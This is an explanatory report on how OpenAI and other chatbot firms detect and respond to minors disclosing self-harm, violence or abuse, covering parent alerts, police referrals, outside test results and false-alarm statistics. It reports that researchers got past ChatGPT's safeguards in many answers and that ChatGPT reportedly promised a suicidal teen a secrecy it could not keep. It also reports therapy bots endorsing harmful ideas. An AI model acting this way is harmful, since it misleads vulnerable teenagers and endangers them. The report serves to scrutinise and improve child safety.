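
When a minor discloses danger, ChatGPT answers at once, with no human involved. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists what the chatbot should do for someone at risk of self-harm: avoid helping with it, calm the situation, show local crisis resources, and encourage the person to contact a mental health professional or somebody they trust. In the most serious cases, ChatGPT should direct them to emergency help. OpenAI's partner ThroughLine supplies the local helplines.

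OpenAI added principles for under-18s in December 2025 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Under these principles, ChatGPT should urge a teenager at imminent risk to contact emergency services or a crisis line. OpenAI describes the principles as its intended model behaviour, so a teenager might get a worse answer in practice.

#### Detection and human review

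OpenAI's software scans what a minor types. If it detects a serious self-harm concern, a small team of specially trained reviewers looks for signs of acute distress, according to *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for families. A reviewer who can see the surrounding conversation should be able to tell a suicide plan from a song lyric or a complaint about homework.

The reviewer still has less to go on than a counsellor at 988. In OpenAI's account of the process, reviewers don't speak to the teenager, so they can't ask whether she has already hurt herself or who is at home. Neither OpenAI's help page nor *Introducing parental controls* (2025), the post that launched the alerts, sets a deadline for the review. For a girl who wrote "tonight", an alert the next morning could be too late.

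#### What her mother receives

If the reviewers find signs of acute distress, OpenAI alerts the linked parent by email, text message or phone notification. Alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked, but a parent can opt out. In the alert, OpenAI tells the parent that activity on the account may indicate a serious self-harm concern and provides crisis helplines and other resources.

Parental controls never let parents read their teenager's chats, and OpenAI shares only what it considers necessary to support the teenager's safety. OpenAI does not specify whether that would include the word "tonight". A mother who knew her daughter had said "tonight" would presumably stay with her until morning, while one who received only a general warning might wait for a good moment to talk.

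Global News points out that all of this requires the parent and the teenager to agree to link their accounts. One sends an invitation and the other accepts it. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. Either side can end the link whenever they like, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does so. A girl who has begun to hide her feelings from her family could therefore unlink before she discloses anything. Her mother would know about the unlinking but would get no alert about anything she disclosed afterward.

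OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that it might sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, but said it thought that was better than staying silent. Outside testers have since found that explicit messages about suicide often produced no alert.

#### If no parent can be reached

In September 2025, OpenAI was still deciding when to contact the police or other emergency services about a teenager. It gave the example of an imminent threat to life when it could not reach a parent. Its fuller account of police referrals, published seven months later, covers only "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

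A 15-year-old whose account is not linked to a parent's gets a crisis referral, and OpenAI has not described a settled procedure for doing more. If a caller to 988 refused every safer option, the counsellor would have to send help. OpenAI might do the same in an extreme case, since federal law allows it, but a family could not rely on OpenAI to do so.

### A threat against a classmate

The 16-year-old's threat goes through a different review. OpenAI uses software to look for possible violence, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists. Trained staff then assess what the software flags, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the case as low risk, ban the account, or pass the case on for a more detailed investigation.

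That investigation uses structured criteria, which OpenAI does not describe in its public account. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies law enforcement. The boy would not have to state his target, means and timing for the threat to qualify.

OpenAI's policy covers some threats that a California therapist's duty does not. The therapist is liable only if the patient has threatened a reasonably identifiable victim, while OpenAI could refer a boy who wrote that he would attack "someone at school". But the policy is narrower in another respect, because the therapist's duty doesn't require the violence to be imminent. If the boy wrote in June that he would attack a particular classmate when school started again in September, his therapist would have to act, but OpenAI might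 decide that the risk was not imminent.

OpenAI's account of its referrals does not mention warning the intended victim or the school, though it allows for contacting "others who are best positioned to help" in some sensitive cases. The classmate would most likely depend on the police to find him.

#### When his parents would hear about it

For the first ten months, OpenAI's parent alerts covered only self-harm. In July 2026, the company extended them to cases where it deactivates a linked teenage account for violent threats or acts of violence (*Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026). OpenAI consulted Moonshot, an organisation that works to prevent online violence. Moonshot's founder, Vidhya Ramalingam, called such a notice "a critical first step" in giving families the chance to intervene early.

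OpenAI would notify the boy's parents only if it banned him, even if reviewers found his chats worrying. The parents would then learn that the reason was conversations relating to acts of violence, which account action OpenAI had taken, and how to contact its support staff. They might not learn the classmate's name. They would have to decide what to do about their son, possibly without knowing whether OpenAI had also called the police.

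Once a company bans a user, it can't see what they do next unless they return. OpenAI says it bans a user's other accounts and tries to detect new ones, but the Tumbler Ridge attacker still opened a second account.

### How OpenAI's rules have changed

OpenAI added most of these steps within about fourteen months:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2025 | Promised alerts to parents within a month |
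| 29 September 2025 | Launched parental controls, with alerts about possible self-harm |
| 18 December 2025 | Published principles for under-18s and began to introduce age prediction |
| 28 April 2026 | Described its human review and its threshold for telling the police |
| 16 July 2026 | Extended parent alerts to accounts banned over violence |
| 18 August 2026 | Launched ChatGPT for Teens and announced alerts about eating disorders |
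| 30 October 2026 | Announced new limits on violent conversations and reported its police referrals for the third quarter |

OpenAI promised parent alerts shortly after Adam Raine's parents sued, and it published the April post about two months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Whether or not these events influenced it, nothing in the table requires OpenAI to keep its current process. It could raise its threshold for an alert at any time, within the limits of state law.

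The October changes address threats at an earlier stage. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) explains that ChatGPT will be able to close a chat automatically if the user keeps returning to violence or the idea of badly hurting someone. After several such closures, OpenAI may pause the account temporarily. The company is working on alerts to tell parents about these pauses, so the parents of a boy whose messages fall short of a ban could still be warned in some cases.

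OpenAI is also restricting what teenagers can learn about weapons and security systems, even when they show no sign of violent intent. It said the new safeguards would begin to roll out within a few weeks but gave no specific dates. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the company did not define the warning signs that would make ChatGPT more cautious. OpenAI did say that teenagers could still use the chatbot to calm a conflict, seek support and contact a trusted adult.

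Ending the chat could work against that last aim. A boy who types that he hates a classmate and keeps imagining hurting him may be planning to do it, or he may be trying to talk himself out of it. A crisis counsellor would keep him talking in either case. If ChatGPT stops answering, it can no longer encourage him to speak to anyone, and he reveals nothing more that a reviewer could use.

### What OpenAI's counts reveal

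OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but did not say how many of the referred users were minors. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, the company also did not disclose which countries the referrals went to, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, how many led to an arrest, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

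200 is very few for a service with over a billion users. OpenAI may refer only the clearest cases, or it may miss many dangerous ones. Nobody outside the company can tell which without knowing how many cases the reviewers considered and what later happened in the ones they dismissed.

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports of two cases. One was a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other involved a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. Rijo reports that OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI handed over only what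 he typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

The complaint would matter just as much to a teenager. A boy who writes "I'd do it on Friday" could be describing a plan or answering a question about when he would return a library book. An investigator who saw only his half of the conversation would struggle to tell which.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. It is supposed to explain how OpenAI detects and responds to violence and other dangers, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". The company has not listed the figures it will publish, so it has not committed to reporting the number of parent alerts, police referrals about minors or false positives.

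OpenAI made 126,597 reports of sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline between January and June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Per quarter, it made roughly 300 times as many of these reports as police referrals, although several reports can concern the same user or image. One reason for the difference is that only the CyberTipline reports are compulsory. Another is that software can match an uploaded image against a library of known abuse images, but there is no such library of sincere threats.

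The same page lists 28 emergency requests in which government agencies asked OpenAI for a user's data. These are not cases in which the company alerted authorities on its own initiative.

### Other companies

Other companies differ first in whether they let minors use their chatbots at all. The table lists policies that the companies announced or had in force in 2024 and 2025. They revise these policies often, so some may have changed.

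| Company and chatbot | Who could use it | What a parent could do or see |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | Teenagers from 13, and younger children whose parents managed their accounts | Turn it off for a younger child, and get a notice when the child first used it |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Teenagers from 13 | In October 2025, Meta announced that parents would be able to block its AI characters and see the topics their teenagers discussed with AI |
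| Character.AI | From November 2025, only adults could have open-ended chats | Get a weekly summary of the time spent and the characters used, without the conversations |
| Snap (My AI) | Teenagers from 13 | Stop My AI from replying to their teenager |
| xAI (Grok) | Teenagers from 13 with a parent's permission | Give or refuse permission |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Adults only | Nothing, because there were no accounts for teenagers |

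Most of these tools let parents control access or follow a child's general use, but don't alert them when something is wrong. The option to turn off My AI does not help a girl whose parents have left it on. A weekly summary could show a mother that her daughter had spent thirty hours with one character, but it would not mention suicide, and it would arrive days after the girl wrote that she planned to kill herself that night.

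A list of topics could reveal more than an OpenAI alert does, because it might show a parent that a teenager had been talking about family conflict or mental health even when no reviewer had seen any sign of danger. This could bring the 15-year-old help earlier, but it could also discourage her from raising the subject at all. In the 14-year-old's case, the stepfather could be the one reading the list.

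An age limit of 18 avoids many of these questions in principle, but it doesn't help teenagers who give a false age. Anthropic looks for signs that a user is a minor and closes accounts that it confirms belong to one. But if a 15-year-old mentioned her age in the same message as her plan, closing her account would end the conversation in which she had asked for help. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors has a similar drawback. It prevents some harmful conversations, but minors who would have disclosed danger in them may tell another chatbot instead or not disclose it at all.

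### A child who discloses abuse at home

OpenAI's process works least well for a teenager in danger from a parent, such as a 14-year-old whose stepfather beats him. Its parent alerts cover self-harm, violence by the teenager and, since the August announcement, eating disorders. These dangers all come from the teenager's own behaviour, and OpenAI assumes that a parent is the person who can help.

If the boy writes only about the beatings, none of those alerts should go out. That protects him from his stepfather's reaction, but no adult learns what is happening. His account also doesn't clearly meet the threshold for a police referral, because "harm to others" most naturally means harm by the user to somebody else, and he is the victim. In the Brazilian case, the same process did reach a child in danger from a parent, but the user was the parent.

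#### Reports to the CyberTipline

Most of what OpenAI has published about protecting children from abuse concerns sexual exploitation, and it treats the user as the likely offender. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), OpenAI commits to reporting and banning anyone who uploads or requests child sexual abuse material. If there is evidence of ongoing abuse, its staff investigate further and send extra information for priority handling.

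This could help a child who appears in an abuser's images, but it works poorly when the child is the user. The rule makes no exception for victims, so a girl who uploaded a picture to show what a relative had done to her would fall under it just as an offender would. The report might lead the police to her, but she could lose her account in the meantime and think she was being punished for telling.

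OpenAI also reports "child endangerment" to the CyberTipline, according to its figures for the first half of 2025. The company says these reports contain information about the user responsible for illegal content and about the minor victim, although the phrase sounds broad enough to include a beating. It again assumes that the user and the victim are different people. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI reported 126,226 pieces of content in 126,597 reports, so it seems unlikely that many of the reports were about a child's own description of abuse.

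The newest measures also target offenders. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced warnings that interrupt people who try to find abuse material, explain the consequences and direct them to specialist support. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) adds that the company removes the conversation and pauses the person's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours.

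#### When an alert could reach the abuser

Children who are being abused often disclose more than one thing. Suppose the 14-year-old writes that his stepfather beats him and that he wants to die. Saying he wants to die could trigger a self-harm alert to whichever adult has linked an account to his. If that adult is the stepfather, OpenAI will have told the man who beats him that something is seriously wrong, and the stepfather may guess that the boy has been talking about the abuse.

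The alert would not include the boy's words, which gives him some protection. But the published process includes no check on whether the linked parent is safe to contact, and reviewers could not alert another adult instead because each teenager can link to only one. A Californian school counsellor would have to consider whether telling a parent would endanger him. OpenAI's reviewers may well apply a similar rule in private, but the boy has no way to know that before he types.

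He could unlink the accounts first. OpenAI would then notify his stepfather that he had done so, and he might have to explain why.

A threat could have the same result. If the boy wrote that he was going to stab his stepfather the next time the man hit him, OpenAI might ban the account for violence and tell the stepfather about the ban. The notice would describe the boy as the danger and leave out the beatings that led to the threat.

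That leaves ChatGPT's reply. Under OpenAI's principles for under-18s, ChatGPT should encourage teenagers to seek offline support from people they trust and take extra care with requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. A good reply would help the boy think of an adult outside the house, such as a teacher, and might give him the number of a child abuse hotline. If he told the teacher, the teacher would be legally required to report it to the authorities. If he told nobody else, neither OpenAI's published process nor any of the parental tools other companies had announced would send a report to child protective services.

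## How well do alerts and crisis referrals work?

Two advocacy groups tested ChatGPT in autumn 2026 using accounts registered to teenagers. Most of the linked parent accounts received no alert, even after explicit messages about suicide. ChatGPT gave crisis referrals more reliably, but one group found that it missed over a quarter of those it should have given.

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute ran the larger test. Its staff ran a full set of tests on ChatGPT in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. They used more than 4,000 prompts in total and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't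 work as promised* (2026). The institute says it has complete editorial independence, and funding from OpenAI would not readily explain such a harsh rating.

The Center for Countering Digital Harm, known until this year as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, ran a smaller test from 13 to 16 October. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, it set up four accounts for supposed 13-year-olds in the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland. Researchers asked the same 30 questions from each account, which produced 120 first answers. The questions were split equally among suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and substance abuse. The center has a stake in the results, since it says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI (Newsroom America, *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds*, 2026).

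### Parent alerts

Both groups linked teenage accounts to parent accounts and waited to see what arrived:

| Test | What the testers typed | Alerts to parents |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's 450 prompts | Messages about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | Two: one about suicide and self-harm, one about disordered eating |
| The institute's new accounts (more than a dozen) | Conversations of up to an hour on the same subjects | None |
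| The center's four accounts | 30 questions each, ten of them about suicide and self-harm | Three, all about suicide and self-harm: two in Ireland, one in Britain |

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts for 450 prompts, but this is not a failure rate. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, but showing a teenager a hotline number is a much milder step than contacting a parent. One alert can also cover everything a teenager typed that evening, so OpenAI did not need to send 251. It is more troubling that neither alert was followed by another as the testers continued sensitive conversations.

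The lack of alerts to parents on the new accounts is harder to excuse. The institute received alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and took this as a sign that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. Such a system would serve the 15-year-old poorly if she had never mentioned suicide before the night she planned to die.

OpenAI says instead that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active. Linking two accounts can take several hours because the company first checks the adult's identity to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong person. OpenAI told Tech Times UK that it has committed to alerting parents in under an hour once the accounts are linked. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours without producing an alert.

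The center's test helps to judge this dispute because its researchers waited at least a day after linking the accounts before they began. The British and Irish parents then received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, so an account doesn't need weeks of sensitive history to set off an alert. Luck is a poor explanation for the difference between the two tests. If OpenAI alerted parents in half of such cases, the chance of no alert from 13 new accounts would be about 1 in 8,000. Incomplete linking could explain the difference, but the two groups also typed different things, and OpenAI may have changed its system between the tests.

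Incomplete linking cannot easily explain why the American and Canadian parents received no alerts, since their accounts had the same head start. The researchers monitored those parents' inboxes and in-app notifications for at least five days after the test. But four accounts are far too few to estimate how often alerts work. Two alerted parents out of four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%, and one account per country is not enough to show that American families fare worse than Irish ones.

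The center said OpenAI had failed to notify parents "in almost all cases". That is fair if each of the 120 conversations is a case, although a third of them concerned substance abuse, which OpenAI did not design its alerts to cover. Half the parents, however, learned of a danger within minutes. Counting by family is better for the 15-year-old's mother, since she needs only one alert to check on her daughter.

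None of the center's four parents received an alert about eating disorders, although OpenAI had announced such alerts in August. The institute did receive one, on a paid account registered to a 13-year-old, whereas the center used only free accounts. A single alert is not enough to tell whether payment made a difference.

Parents are likely to expect more than this. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who said that parents who take the announcements at face value will believe the chatbot "will tell you if your kid is in trouble". A parent who gets no alert can't tell whether the child is fine or the alert has failed, and may watch the child less closely.

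These tests also assume that OpenAI has the child's age right, but it never did for the institute's testers who had registered as adults. According to Fried's *Not safe for kids* (2026), OpenAI replied that it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to predict an age. In the meantime, it gives the user some added protection, though less than ChatGPT for Teens provides. Two weeks is reasonable for sorting out an account's settings but too long for a child who discloses a suicide plan on the second day.

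### Crisis referrals

A crisis referral should be easier to get right than an alert, because it needs no linked parent or human reviewer. After the August launch, ChatGPT still missed more than one in four of the referrals that the Youth AI Safety Institute considered warranted across the mental health conditions it tested. ChatGPT also fell short on three of the five severe harms for which the institute sets a 95% pass mark. Some protections had worsened since the summer, though the teenage version did not necessarily cause the decline, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model over the same weeks.

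OpenAI answered that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s during the period. This claim and the institute's finding could both be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 teenagers needed a hotline in July and ChatGPT showed one to 700 of them, and that 2,000 needed one in September and it showed one to 1,400. Displays would have doubled, but ChatGPT would still have missed 30% of the teenagers who needed help. OpenAI would have to publish the share of these teenagers that ChatGPT missed to rebut the institute's finding.

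#### Referrals beside harmful answers

The institute found that ChatGPT generally did not give instructions that would help someone harm themselves, but the center judged 49 of its 120 first answers (41%) harmful. Part of the gap comes from what each group counted. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) explains that the center classed an answer as harmful if it contained information that could enable dangerous behaviour, or if it made that behaviour seem normal or attractive. The center still classed such an answer as harmful if it also included a warning or a hotline number.

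Many of the harmful answers included a crisis referral, so the 41% is not the share of answers without one. These answers are still bad for a child, who could be given a number to call and, a few lines away, something that makes it easier to get hurt. The institute's figure is the one to use for how often ChatGPT points a suicidal teenager to help.

The center's researchers then returned to the 71 answers they had judged safe and spent up to 20 more minutes on each, trying to get past the safeguards. They succeeded with 49, which brought the total to 98 unsafe answers out of 120, or 82%. OpenAI paused the Irish teenager's account partway through, and the researchers counted the attempts they could not finish as safe. As Brinsa points out, neither percentage measures how often an ordinary teenager gets a bad answer, and the higher one applies to someone determined to get one.

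OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the center's method is not applied consistently across AI products. Such inconsistency would be a good reason not to conclude that ChatGPT is worse than its rivals, but it has no bearing on whether the American and Canadian parents should have received an alert.

In August 2025 the same group classed more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT responses as dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. The drop to 41% is encouraging, but differences between the two tests may account for part of it, so it is hard to say whether the answers have improved.

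#### Long conversations and promises of secrecy

An earlier Common Sense Media assessment found that ChatGPT did well in short exchanges but struggled to keep appropriate boundaries in long ones. The center asked each of its 30 questions in a new conversation, so the first answers it collected would not reveal this weakness. A teenager who confides in a chatbot every night is more exposed to it, particularly if the most serious disclosure comes at the end of a two-hour conversation about something else.

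Torney also said that ChatGPT would tell a teenager discussing suicide that it was not going to tell anybody. ChatGPT should not promise this, because OpenAI may alert a parent. If a chatbot promises a girl secrecy and her mother then gets an alert, the girl may well decide never to confide in either again.

#### Studies of other chatbots

Academic researchers have run similar tests on a wider range of products. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster and colleagues (2025) tested 25 chatbots by posing as adolescents in three emergencies, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. General-purpose assistants responded appropriately in 83% of conversations and gave referrals in 73%, compared with 22% and 11% for companion chatbots. A teenager who tells a companion chatbot about an assault may therefore be much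 less likely to hear where to get help than one who tells a general-purpose assistant. Of all these tests, the sexual assault scenario is the closest to a disclosure of abuse.

*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) tested ten therapy and companion chatbots. Clark posed as troubled teenagers and proposed harmful or unwise ideas, which the chatbots endorsed in 19 of 60 cases. One idea was to pursue a relationship with an older teacher, which a human therapist would probably have recognised as possible abuse. Both studies used chatbots available in 2025, and newer models may do better.

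### The limits of outside testing

No child was in danger in any of these tests, so strictly speaking, the alerts that parents received were false alarms and OpenAI was right not to send the others. Researchers count the missing alerts as failures because they assume that OpenAI could not have distinguished the tests from real crises.

That assumption may sometimes be wrong. OpenAI's reviewers can look at the surrounding conversation before deciding whether to contact a parent. An account that opens one new chat after another, each with a single alarming question on a different subject, doesn't look much like a distressed 13-year-old's. If a reviewer suspected a test and sent nothing, the center would have recorded the right decision as a failure.

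The missing alerts could also have a more ordinary cause. The classifier may not have flagged the messages, the reviewers may have been too busy to reach them, or a notification may not have been delivered. Each problem would need a different fix. Nobody outside OpenAI can see which conversations reached a reviewer, so the tests can show that an alert didn't arrive but not why.

Scripted messages also differ from what children write. Testers tend to state the danger plainly to see whether the system reacts. A real teenager might hint at it, joke about it or mention it once in a month of talk about school, which would be harder for software to detect. But a real account also has a history, which could help a reviewer notice a change. The tests could therefore overstate or understate how well OpenAI's system works.

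Better evidence would have to come from the companies, and none of them publishes the cases it missed. OpenAI could count the conversations that its software flagged and its reviewers dismissed, but it would not automatically learn what happened to those teenagers. It would know even less about the ones its software never flagged. Some missed cases become public when a family sues, but those are the ones that ended worst, so they can't be used to estimate how many others ended safely.

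OpenAI said at the August launch that it would start publishing evaluations for under-18s, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*. If these evaluations grade only the chatbot's replies, they will help parents judge its crisis referrals but not its alerts.

Neither group's alert tests included a child who describes violence at home, a disclosure for which OpenAI has announced no alert.

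## What do false alarms cost?

Even a classifier that rarely makes mistakes can be wrong about most of the teenagers it flags, because very few teenagers are in serious danger in any given week. The harm from a false alarm depends on who is alerted and what they do. One pupil had an awkward visit to the principal's office over a short story, and another spent a night in a cell over a joke.

### How precision depends on the base rate

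Three quantities determine how many alarms are correct:

- The base rate, *b*, is the share of users who are really in danger.
- The sensitivity, *s*, is the share of users in danger whom the classifier flags.
- The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of users not in danger whom the classifier flags anyway.

The chance that a randomly chosen user is in danger and sets off an alarm is *b* × *s*. The chance that a user is safe and sets one off is (1 − *b*) × *f*. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore:

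precision = (*b* × *s*) ÷ [(*b* × *s*) + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

When danger is rare, nearly all users are safe, so even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This figure, from October 2025, appears to be OpenAI's most recent public estimate of the base rate. It covers all ages, and OpenAI warned that it could change materially as its methods improved. OpenAI published its first report on teenage use a year later, but Geo News's account of it mentions no equivalent figure for teenagers.

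The rate among teenagers could well be higher. In a 2023 survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, nearly one in ten American high school students said they had attempted suicide in the past year. Even if each had tried only once, nearly 0.2% of students would have attempted suicide in an average week. Some of these students would never mention it to a chatbot, but many others think about suicide without attempting it.

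#### An example with a million teenagers

Suppose a million teenagers use a chatbot in one week and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are planning or intending suicide. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, both invented for this example.

| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
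| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 11,335 alarms, 1,350 are true, a precision of about 12%, even though the classifier correctly identifies 99% of the safe teenagers. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the precision to 57%.

Precision also depends on what counts as danger. If only a tenth of the 1,500 would act on their thoughts soon, and the aim is to find those 150, precision falls to just over 1%. Most of the other alarms would still concern teenagers with suicidal thoughts, who may need help but probably don't need an ambulance.

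OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

#### What human review changes

OpenAI's reviewers check a flagged chat before the company alerts a parent. Suppose that in the example they pass on 90% of real cases and dismiss 95% of false ones. Parents would then receive 1,215 correct alerts and 499 false ones, which raises precision from 12% to 71%. But the reviewers would also dismiss 135 teenagers who were in danger, so the number missed would rise from 150 to 285.

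Reviewing 11,335 cases at ten minutes each would also occupy about 47 full-time reviewers for every million teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar process for adults, who can name someone for the company to notify if they seem at risk of suicide. A "small team" reviews these cases and aims to finish each within an hour. A small team could meet that target only if the software flagged a much smaller share of users than in the example, or if reviewers spent much less than ten minutes on each case.

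In the adult version, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person, which could make false alarms less harmful. With the same warning, a teenager could speak to her mother first, or explain in the chat that she had been quoting a song. She could also stop writing before a reviewer had enough information to decide.

#### What a lower threshold does

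A company can miss fewer teenagers by lowering the score threshold at which its classifier raises an alarm. The table shows invented rates for three thresholds and assumes that reviewers are equally accurate at each.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Teenagers flagged | Correct alerts after review | False alerts after review | Teenagers in danger who are missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
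| High | 70% | 0.2% | 3,047 | 945 | 100 | 555 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 11,335 | 1,215 | 499 | 285 |
| Low | 98% | 5% | 51,395 | 1,323 | 2,496 | 177 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle reaches 270 more teenagers in danger, with about one and a half extra false alerts for each. Lowering it again, from middle to low, reaches only 108 more, with about 18 extra false alerts for each. The actual tradeoff would probably be worse, because reviewers would have more than four times as many cases and would likely make more mistakes.

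All these figures are for one week. At the middle threshold, the company would send about 26,000 false alerts a year for every million teenagers, though some families would receive more than one.

### What happened when schools monitored pupils

The best real-world evidence on such alarms comes from schools. Thousands of American districts use software to monitor what pupils write on school accounts and devices. Gaggle, one of the main suppliers, covers about six million pupils in roughly 1,500 districts.

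Gaggle's process resembles OpenAI's. Bryan and Lurye (2025) explain in *Why does my boyfriend hit me?* that Gaggle's software scans pupils' writing around the clock and sends a screenshot of anything worrying to the company's reviewers. If the reviewers think it may be serious, Gaggle alerts the school. If the danger looks imminent, Gaggle phones school officials, and in the rare cases when nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the pupil.

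#### How many alerts were false

The clearest figures come from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle raised more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, according to an Associated Press analysis described in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 caused by homework. By their judgment, precision was a little over a third, even after human review.

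The software looks for more than suicide and violence, so this figure is not the precision of suicide alerts alone. Officials called pupils in one photography class to the principal's office over suspected nudity, but the pupils' backup copies showed the alarm was false. The district later adjusted the software to reduce such mistakes. Such figures are rare, according to Lurye, because the companies don't disclose their false-alert rates, and the public can learn them only where a school keeps its own count.

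In one year, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of the district's enrolment. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four. Bryn Foster, a pupil there, had to go to the principal's office after writing a short story with a mildly violent scene. She told reporters that she was glad the school was being safe but thought it "a bit much". A counsellor at another Vancouver school said that even a false alarm gives her a chance to meet a pupil she may not know. If the alarm leads only to such a meeting, the pupil loses very little.

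#### When the police became involved

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with friends on her school account when they teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. She replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her mother, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

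A new Tennessee law also contributed. It required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left the school little room to ask the girl what she had meant. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

Lurye reports another case that is closer to a chatbot company's police referral, because no school was involved in the decision to report. A teenage girl joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's detection software picked it up, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. A teacher who overheard the same joke could have asked her about it before calling anyone.

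Alerts can also lead to forced psychiatric assessment. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of these children may have been close to suicide, and the count does not separate them from those who could have gone home with a parent. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, said that a very large number of children who are involuntarily examined remember it as traumatic and damaging.

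#### When help arrived in time

School officials in Lawrence also say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. That would be a small share of 1,200 alerts, and the officials may have been counting over a longer period, but averting a few dozen attempts would justify many unnecessary conversations about homework. A Vancouver counsellor said that families often don't know their child is struggling until the school calls.

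A middle school pupil near Seattle, who may have been a victim of trafficking, used Gaggle to ask for help. The district's former superintendent, Susan Enfield, said the pupil knew that a particular staff member was reading what they wrote. Monitoring worked here because the child knew about it and could predict who would respond. A teenager writing to a chatbot usually doesn't know who, if anyone, will read the message.

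#### Does monitoring reduce suicide or violence?

Nobody has shown that AI monitoring saves lives. In a 2023 review, RAND found only "scant evidence" of either its benefits or its risks, and no comprehensive study of how it affects suicide prevention. Officials who say it has saved lives are usually judging from individual cases, and they cannot know what would have happened without the alert.

Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND researchers, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention if a school has too few counsellors to respond. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, about as much as employing one more counsellor. Schools in Owasso, Oklahoma, received close to 1,000 alerts in 2023–24, but a nonbinary pupil there, Nex Benedict, died by suicide that year after relentless bullying. Federal investigators later found that the district had shown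 "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment.

### What happens to reports of child abuse

Child protective services were handling uncertain reports long before schools began using monitoring software. According to the latest federal figures, summarised in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), agencies received an estimated 4.365 million referrals (allegations of abuse or neglect) in the year to September 2024. They accepted 47.1% for a response and screened out the rest, for example because the referral alleged nothing that counts as abuse or gave too little information to act on.

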